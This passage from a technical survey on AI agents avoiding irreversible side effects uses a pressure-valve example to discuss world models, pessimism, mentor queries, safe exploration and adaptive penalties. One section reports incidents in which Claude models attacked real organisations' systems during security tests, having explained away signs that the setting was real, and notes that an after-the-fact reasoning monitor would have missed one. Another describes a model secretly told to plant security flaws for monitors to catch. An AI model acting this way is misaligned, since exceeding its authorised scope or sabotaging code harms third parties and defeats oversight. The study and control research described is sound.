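| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Simulations attached to the wrong candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True notes improved the models' results and misplaced notes worsened them, so the models were clearly using the notes. The models' own simulations made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked. The two larger models made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but most of the impossible actions they caught were ones they would have rated lowest anyway. Simulations written by Qwen3.8-27B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 5 points because they contained knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

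Over whole tasks, by contrast, Qwen3.8-27B completed 81.3% of 134 new games without simulations, 90.3% with its own, and 88.8% when it saw the true result of every candidate action. When it followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time, though this was still twice the usual rate for a first visit. Notes that made no predictions and only listed what the agent had last seen in each place raised its success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations helped mainly by bringing the agent's memories and guesses to its attention when it was choosing what to do.

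Simulations raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it reached 77.6% when it took its first choice without rating any candidates. Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one predictable environment and looked only one step ahead, and that larger models may behave differently.

Other studies have found a similar gap between predicting well and acting well. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers trained agents to predict what they would see next, and repeated the training with mismatched observations. Prediction accuracy fell by 15.3% to 61.6%, but success on the first attempt changed by no more than 2.75%. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in grid worlds often represented the state and the value of their actions more reliably than their behavior suggested.

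Simulating full opening would therefore help an agent most if it knew about burst pipes but hadn't considered them. If it had never learned that this pipe is weak, simulating the action again would repeat the mistake.

To do better, the agent needs outside information. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Heo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get some. Their agent predicts the intended effect of an action, lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and tests them by looking at existing evidence or taking actions that change nothing. It goes ahead with the original action only if the tests rule out every suspected error. They report that this outperformed stronger baselines. Before opening the valve, such an agent might suspect that the catch tank is nearly full and read the gauge. This is sensible when a harmless test exists, but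 reading a gauge can't reveal the effect of a mechanism that the agent hasn't thought to suspect.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

Most evaluations of world models mix ordinary steps with unusual ones. Only a few separately measure how well the models predict when an action or its consequence is new.

In one such comparison, by Chen and Chen, the best action in 572 of the decisions was to visit or open something the agent had not yet come across. Supplying true results raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, so good foresight would have helped most here. The models' own simulations changed accuracy by −3.0 to +2.1 points.

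In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent learned science tasks in a text simulation, and its behavior gradually moved away from the data used to train its world model. A world model that stayed fixed predicted 81% of results exactly at first, but only 68% later. A model that kept learning from the agent's latest steps stayed between 84% and 86%. It also predicted 73% to 75% of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about half for the fixed model. An ending is final in a similar way to a disaster, though it isn't necessarily one. However, the updated model could learn about endings from the agent's own experience, and we want an agent to foresee a burst pipe without having to experience one first.

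A model can even have a low prediction error when its forecasts barely depend on the action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) explains how this happens in models trained on video. Much of the next frame follows from the current one, so a model can predict well by assuming that things will continue as before. Training scores its forecast for the recorded action and never compares it with a forecast for an alternative. Similarly, a model of the vessel might predict the next minute's pressure accurately from the last minute's, yet give nearly the same forecast for a closed valve and a fully open one. An impact penalty based on those forecasts would be close to zero for every action.

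Some evidence from robotics is encouraging. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows a video model generating plausible results for arm movements that were absent from its final stage of training, thanks to broader training beforehand. But the evidence consists of example videos, and a new movement of a familiar arm follows familiar mechanics, whereas a burst pipe does not.

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) gave agents short stories in which they could consult some records and then travel back in time to change an event. Reading a record only gave them information under one rule, but under a second rule it made whatever they read permanently true. The second rule thus made an ordinary action irreversible and left almost everything else the same. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head is on a van. Under the second rule, an agent that looks at a photo and sees the head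 still in the hall can no longer go back and load it, so looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Under the familiar rule, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no mistakes. Under the new rule, they read the record they should have avoided in 28%, 39% and 56% of runs, respectively, while DeepSeek Flash did so in only 4%. Sonnet's success rate fell from 94% to 67%. The other three models understood the rule, since after reading the record they almost always gave up the blocked change or said that it would fail, but they hadn't applied the rule before reading.

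Adding a sentence to the rule to point out that reading can make some changes impossible removed between a third and a half of these errors. When Zhang put the same reminder beside every record, including harmless ones, the error rates fell to 3%, 6% and 1%. The reminder didn't say which record was dangerous, so the models must have worked that out themselves. This is a good reason to check every action, even with a predictor no better than the agent. But these models could reason from a rule in the prompt, whereas nobody has told the valve agent when the pipe bursts. Even notes naming exactly what each record would fix in place didn't help GPT-4o-mini, an older model, which made the error in 81% of runs with them and 72% without notes.

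Caution that an agent learns with familiar tools may not carry over to new ones. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, such as deleting an event or sending an email. After training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, completed 99% of familiar office tasks, up from 53%, and 83% of tasks with unfamiliar shopping tools, up from 74%. But the models had tied the habit of asking to the names of the tools they practised with, and they lost much of it when the tools were new. Labelling the new tools as destructive helped only a little.

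### Harm to something the model leaves out

A world model can also fail because it has no way to describe the thing that gets damaged. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses this problem in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In its example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner whose model records whether each patch of ground is oily can find a route that includes cleaning up a few patches. If the model doesn't include oil, it predicts the same state for the clean route and the oily one.

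More data doesn't help such a model, because its records have no variable for oil. An impact regularizer doesn't help either, because the model predicts no difference between a world with oil and one without. Even a designer who knows about the leak can't directly instruct the planner to avoid it. In the valve example, a world model that tracks the pressure, the valve opening and the level in the catch tank might predict all three perfectly after full opening and still predict no harm, because it has no variable for the ground outside.

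The risk of overlooking side effects is greater when the model is learned from data. Klassen and colleagues point out that people used to write the planner's model and its goal together, and had to think about what belonged in both. Someone who gives a goal to a learned model may not know which facts it represents. However, they say a general-purpose model with a large vocabulary may include side effects that the person never considered. They recommend training models to predict more effects of an action than the goal requires. Their paper is a position paper, and its examples use handwritten models that include the relevant facts.

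Language models partly solve this problem because they can describe almost anything, including contaminated ground. But they still depend on the description of the situation they are given. If nobody mentions that the tank overflows towards a well, the forecast will probably leave out the well.

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in software. A coding agent's change to one program can pass all of that program's tests and still break other programs that rely on it. A map of known dependencies shows what a change might affect, but some connections are missing. Su and colleagues made many changes to test systems, recorded which components broke, and trained a language model to predict the breakages from the change and the map. They scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted breakages that occurred with the share of all breakages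 that the model predicted, and has a maximum of 1.

| Breakages | Map only | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All, in new artificial systems | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Through unmapped connections, in artificial systems | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Through unmapped connections, in real software libraries | 0.137 | 0.198 |

The model therefore learned something from experience about connections missing from the map, but its scores for them remained low. Su and colleagues explain that some error is unavoidable because two systems can have the same map and respond differently to the same change. Even so, the training helped agents working on real libraries identify 50% of the affected components before acting, up from 28%, and leave fewer of them broken.

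The researchers got this experience by deliberately breaking things and restoring the system after each attempt, which nobody can do with a chemical plant. The forecasts' value also depended on their purpose. Of two predictors with the same F1, one was better for planning repairs in advance and the other for choosing the least harmful change. Where checking every component took little effort, doing so could work better than relying on the predictions.

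### Wrong about whether the setting is real

A forecast can get every physical step right and still be wrong about whether the consequences are real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

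A belief of this kind can cancel out an otherwise accurate prediction. Suppose the valve agent correctly predicts that opening the valve fully would cause a loss of 90 in a real plant, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the plant is real. If it counts simulated damage as harmless, its expected loss is $0.05\times90=4.5$, close to the mean loss of 4 recorded for the 20% setting. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.9, and learning more about pipes would not correct this.

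In July, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this claim as too strong because it had relied on the models' stated beliefs. The later assessment attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their surroundings were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

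The evidence is clearest for Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in response to only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the system was real. At one point in the incident, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action in about 45% of replays with or without them.

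The model abandoned its original plan when it was told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its view of the setting had some influence on its actions, but only when the evidence was clear. A reminder of which systems were within the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. These replays are imperfect reconstructions, and another program judged most of the responses, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

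The other incidents involved different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized its target as a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack, which in this report's terms is closer to a value error than a prediction error. An internal research model stopped once it realized its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when researchers replayed the episode.

In a simulated reconstruction, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

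Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on records of these incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught such behavior, but one that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. A predictive guardrail that gets its description of the plant from the agent could likewise conclude that the valve isn't real and approve opening it fully.

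## Choosing when the effect cannot be pinned down

At high pressure, the mean loss in the valve log is 29 with the valve closed and 5 with it 20% open. For full opening, any loss from 0 to 100 is consistent with the log. The agent still has to choose a setting, so it needs a rule for choosing when it knows only a range for a setting's loss.

### Acting on the worst case

Offline reinforcement learning often relies on *pessimism*, which means judging each action by the worst result compatible with the data. Let $U(a)$ be the highest mean loss that action $a$ could have. A pessimistic agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the lowest $U$. If the bounds are right, then for every other action $a$,

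$$\text{loss}(\hat a)\le U(\hat a)\le U(a)$$

If we take the recorded means as exact, the worst-case mean losses for the three settings are 29, 5 and 100. The agent therefore opens the valve to 20%, which guarantees a mean loss of at most 5. If the mean loss at full opening would have been 1, the agent gives up 4 points on every such shift and never learns that full opening was better.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the idea to an agent whose designers can't list the outcomes they fear. The agent keeps a collection of world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then follows the policy that does best in the worst of them. Suppose it assigns a probability of 92% to a model in which the outlet pipe holds and 8% to one in which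 the pipe bursts. With $\beta=0.9$, it considers only the first model and may open the valve fully, but with $\beta=0.95$ it also considers the second and so doesn't open the valve fully.

Their main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The agent will never be the first to cause $E$, with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true environment. The proof uses a copy of that environment in which all reward stops forever once $E$ happens, and $c_E$ is the copy's initial probability divided by the true environment's. Until $E$ happens, both environments produce the same observations, so the copy never becomes less probable relative to the true environment. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so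 the agent does something else or lets a mentor choose, even if nobody has described $E$ to it.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the true environment. If that raised $w(\mu)$ to one half, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough.

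The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. The agent's collection of models must include the true environment, and the necessary calculations are generally infeasible in practice. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, because a valve's first full opening is unprecedented whether it saves a vessel or bursts a pipe.

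### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can instead limit how far the agent departs from what the operators do. For example, they can require the agent to choose each setting with at most $c$ times the operators' probability of choosing it at the same pressure. Since losses can't be negative, the agent's mean loss is then at most $c$ times theirs, and proving this doesn't require a model of the plant.

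At high pressure, the operators open the valve to 20% nine times out of ten, and their mean loss is 7.4. With $c=1.1$, the agent may choose the 20% opening up to 99% of the time, which lowers the mean loss to 5.2, and the mean loss is guaranteed not to exceed 8.1. The operators never open the valve fully, so the agent can't either, whatever the value of $c$.

The guarantee assumes that the log includes everything the operators looked at when they chose. It also weakens over a sequence of decisions because the factor multiplies, so a factor of 1.1 per decision grows to $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, over 20 decisions.

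A looser rule accepts any new policy that is sure to be no worse than the trusted one. Suppose the trusted policy is a 20% opening, and nobody knows how corrosive a batch is. The penalty for a 20% opening is 3 if the batch is mild and 9 if it is corrosive, while the penalties for a 25% opening are 2 and 8. An agent that compares the worst case for 25% with the best case for 20% will reject the change, even though 25% is one point better for either kind of batch. Comparing the policies under the same hypothesis avoids this mistake. It doesn't help with a full opening, which is better than 20% if the pipe holds and far worse if it bursts.

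A pessimistic agent has more room to improve on its mentor than a strict imitator does. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and another that earns one half. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It can do this because the mentor has demonstrated both actions.

### Asking first

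An agent can also ask a person. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, proposes that an agent should change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. As Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) describe the method in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, the agent first looks for a plan that leaves every doubtful feature alone. If it finds none, it asks about a few features and plans again. It chooses the questions that minimize its worst-case *regret*, the shortfall from the best result it could have had. A later version, in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, aims to ask as few questions as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If side effects are unavoidable, the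 agent stops work.

If the valve agent had permission to change the vessel pressure and the tank level but not the ground outside, it could open the valve to 20% without asking. If only full opening would relieve the pressure, it would ask whether it may contaminate the ground. But it would ask only if its model predicted contamination, so the questions can correct a value error but not a prediction error. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that such methods assume the agent already knows something about what causes side effects.

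Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, have the agent ask a mentor what to do instead. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's choice there. The agent never observes $\mu$. It relies on the local generalization assumption mentioned earlier, which in this setting is

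$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This means the mentor's action in a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action in the present one. The agent therefore only needs to know what the mentor does in situations like this, and doesn't have to predict what full opening would do.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides the range of situations into sections, and the right action in one section gives no hint about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million shifts, and the agent has asked for help in 1,000 sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 shifts. With $L=1$, each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing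 a catastrophe. The agent then has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all the shifts without a catastrophe, although the mentor would never have caused any.

The result is positive when the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn by ordinary means. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally asks at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever the action it intends to take is one the mentor hasn't demonstrated in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, these are the figures for a million steps:

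| Features | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

A plant with ten gauges would therefore need help most of the time, and a million shifts would take more than 900 years. Plaut and colleagues later proved that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor on average, without prior knowledge or resets, but the dependence on the number of features is still exponential.

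In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) requires more of the supervisor, called the advisor, and gets a stronger result. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent holds a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Over a horizon of 100 million steps, the bounds allow on the order of 100 delegations and an average shortfall of 1% from the best policy, again ignoring constants. But one of the ignored factors is at least the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is over 30,000 for 1,000 hypotheses, so the guarantee becomes meaningful only over far longer horizons.

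Under Kosoy's rule, the valve agent would never open the valve fully unless it thought the advisor might do so. If full opening is sometimes the only way to save the vessel, an advisor who never does it fails to meet the condition for the guarantee, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Small trials

An agent can collect more data by moving outward in small steps, instead of choosing based on the data it already has. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues) uses a probabilistic model to estimate how safe each state is, and has the agent seek reward while limiting its chance of entering an unsafe state.

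A simple version for the valve uses the Lipschitz bounds described earlier. It starts from the overall mean losses of 2 for the closed valve and 4 for the 20% setting, and assumes that the loss rises by at most 0.5 per percentage point. The agent opens the valve as far as it can without the upper bound on the loss exceeding 10. After each trial, it records the loss and calculates the next step. The loss actually rises by 0.1 per point until the pipe bursts just above 60%.

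| Trial | Valve opening | Highest loss expected | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 41.6% | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 49.3% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 55.4% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 60.3% | 10 | 90 |

The first four trials all turn out better than the limit, and the fifth bursts the pipe. More cautious steps to 25% and then 30% would give losses of 4.5 and 5, from which the agent would still learn nothing about the pipe. Gradual trials protect the agent only if something it measures changes before the harm begins.

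Here the pressure in the outlet pipe changes even though the loss does not. According to the flow equations in the section on mechanism, the gauge on the pipe would read 2.3 bar at 25%, 3.0 at 30% and 4.4 at 41.6%. An agent that knows the pipe bursts at about 6 bar could stop at 41.6%. Staged trials are therefore much safer when an engineer has first worked out which reading would give a warning.

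The agent can also test the valve fully open at low vessel pressure, where doing so is safer. The pipe pressure should read 0.85 bar when the vessel is at 1 bar, and 1.7 bar when it is at 2 bar. If the pipe pressure stays at 85% of the vessel pressure, opening the valve fully at 9 bar would produce about 7.6 bar. These two harmless trials would reveal more about the dangerous action than many mild openings at high pressure. They could still miss an effect that appears only at high pressure, such as back pressure from a full catch tank.

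### Adjusting the penalty from experience

The rules so far restrict the agent before it acts. The method that Overman and Bayati published in May 2026 lets it act and adjusts its caution afterwards. The scores $q_i$ that replace AUP's auxiliary Q-functions might come from small language models or simple safety checks. The penalty for action $a$ is the total difference between its scores and those of a baseline action $a_0$:

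$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is now the agent's own score for the action. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and changes the penalty weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

The designer chooses the step size $\eta$ and the target rate of loss $\alpha$. With $\eta=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.01$, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.297, and each safe step lowers it by 0.003.

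If $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline, and the starting weight $\lambda_0$ is at most $\bar\lambda+\eta$, the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen. The main assumptions are that the baseline action causes no loss, that the scores distinguish every other action from the baseline, and that the agent observes its losses. Random errors or bounded delays in observing the losses only add terms that shrink over time.

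Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions at different levels of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing only four random files from the project. The solution with the least effort never had a planted flaw and served as the baseline.

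| Rule | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, although at the 5% target it lost most of the benefit of the better solutions. It also adapted well when the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80%. At a 5% target, it let through 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In the text adventure game *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target reduced ethical violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

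A comparison with ordinary AUP used a gridworld where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents caused harm in about 23% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable penalty earned a reward of 70, while the one with the fixed penalty earned 62. In one winter test, the adjustable agent harmed 55 animals and the fixed one 19. Overman and Bayati regard this as the right trade-off because the agent took more risk when the stakes were lower. That is reasonable if the animals return in spring, but the rule would relax the penalty in the same way even if they didn't return.

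### What a low average is worth

A guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes is useful when each one is small and repairable, but it can be nearly worthless when the harm is irreversible. In the earlier AUP example, a faulty forecast made fully opening the valve look harmless, and only a weight of 7.2 would have kept it closed. If the agent starts with a weight of 0.67, counts each burst pipe as a loss of 1, and uses the step size and target above, it will burst the pipe 22 times before the weight is high enough. Overman and Bayati prove that such a run of losses is possible and that no better analysis of the same update rule could exclude it.

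A higher starting weight delays the problem. If the agent starts at 7.5, it leaves the valve closed at first, but every safe shift lowers the weight by 0.003. After about 100 safe shifts, the weight drops below 7.2 and the agent opens the valve fully. The safe shifts make the agent less careful even though they provide no evidence about full opening.

A stricter target doesn't solve this. To have a 99% chance of no spill in ten years, a plant with three shifts a day needs a spill rate of about one in a million shifts. In this example, the second term of the bound takes about 23 million shifts, or 21,000 years, to shrink to one in a million. A larger step size would shorten the wait, but the first adjustment would still come after the first spill. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

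The average can even fall to zero while disaster becomes certain. Suppose the chance of catastrophe on shift $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. Over 1,000 shifts the average chance is only 0.65%, and it keeps falling. But the chance of getting through all of them is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\cdots\times\frac{1000}{1001}=\frac1{1001}$$

For this reason, Plaut and colleagues require the *total* extra risk of catastrophe to approach zero. Their later work uses an average, but compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that ruins the plant on the first shift falls further behind the mentor on every later shift, so its average can't recover.

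A rate guarantee becomes more useful if designers apply it to warnings instead of disasters. The valve agent could count any reading above 4.5 bar in the outlet pipe as a loss. It would then learn from events that do no damage, and a target of 1% would mean one high reading in 100 shifts. This works only for harm that comes after a high reading.

### When caution does harm

Now suppose a runaway reaction will burst the vessel unless the agent opens the valve fully. Leaving the valve at 20% is certain to cause a harm of 95, while opening it fully could still cause a harm anywhere from 0 to 100. The pessimistic agent lets the vessel burst because it compares only the worst cases, and 95 is less than 100.

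Minimizing the largest possible regret gives a better answer. If the agent stays at 20%, its regret could be as high as 95 points, because full opening might have carried no penalty. If it opens the valve fully, its regret could be at most 5. On an ordinary high-pressure shift, where the penalty for the 20% setting is 5, the same rule keeps the valve at 20%. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the penalty for the worst possible spill, which someone has to decide. If that penalty were 300, the largest regret from full opening would be 205, and the agent would let the vessel burst after all.

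Several of the other methods also assume that a safe fallback exists. Overman and Bayati need a baseline action that causes no loss, and Zhang and colleagues need an agent that can stop. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests a more suitable standard, which calls an agent's performance detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened had nobody deployed the agent. Without the agent, the plant's operators would have run the valve, with a mean loss of 7.4 at high pressure. An agent that does nothing has a mean loss of 29, so its performance is detrimental by this standard. The paper reserves "catastrophic" for performance that undoes much of what people have built up, so the term would cover ruining a water supply but not bursting a pipe.

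Paralysis is a milder form of the same problem. Exact states almost never recur, so an agent that repeats only what it has seen done in its current state can rarely act. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They reply that a pessimistic agent with a mentor eventually does at least as well as the mentor, so its caution can't paralyze it permanently. This is a good answer for routine work, but in an emergency the agent may not reach the mentor's level in time.

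Sometimes the best response is to change the plant. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose *environment shaping*, in which a person makes small changes to the agent's surroundings so that its actions do less damage. In another of their methods, the agent learns from feedback how bad a side effect is and gives up a limited amount of task performance to avoid it. They restrict both methods to effects that aren't catastrophic, but altering the surroundings applies more widely. If the owners fit a pipe that withstands 12 bar, nobody has to work out whether the old one would have burst at 7.6 bar.

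### When the supervisor doesn't know either

An operator who has never opened the valve fully may be no better than the agent at predicting what will happen. How much this matters depends on what the method asks people. Zhang and colleagues' agent asks which changes are acceptable, and most people can say whether they mind contaminated ground. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks what the mentor would do, and a mentor can choose a safe action without knowing what the dangerous one does.

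However, their guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent can have that chance too. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the system.

Cohen and Hutter distinguish between trusting a mentor to notice danger and trusting one to avoid it. A mentor watching an agent may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but would probably never stumble into that sequence when acting alone. This is a strong argument for learning from what mentors do instead of relying on them to intervene. It also explains why Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on pessimism for safety and uses the mentor mainly to set a minimum level of performance. Cohen and colleagues' mentor-guided agent defers to its mentor more often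 when it expects to learn more. In a simple environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and agents that explored for themselves.

None of this enables the mentor to judge an action that is needed only in an emergency. An operator facing a runaway reaction for the first time has to guess, so an agent that asks the operator for help receives only a guess. Asking an engineer months earlier is better, because the engineer has time to look up the burst pressure.

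### Confidence far from the data

Pessimism and staged trials depend on accurate estimates of uncertainty. After 100,000 shifts, the earlier straight-line model predicted a loss of at most 23 from fully opening the valve, but the true loss was 90. A pessimistic agent relying on that limit would open the valve to avoid a certain loss of 29.

Researchers have found the same weakness in robust planning methods. Cohen and Hutter object that many of these methods assume the agent knows every transition probability to within some tolerance. To know that much, the agent would need to have observed each failure it is supposed to avoid. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that an earlier exploration method's safety guarantees are accurate only when there is little uncertainty about the transitions.

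One remedy is to ignore the model's confidence and check how closely the records match the current case. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help whenever no sufficiently similar demonstration supports its intended action. The mentor has never opened this valve fully, so the agent would always ask before doing so, however confident its model was. But the measure of similarity can also be wrong. If it leaves out the level in the catch tank, a single demonstration of opening the valve fully when the tank is empty could lead the agent to do the same without asking when the tank is full.
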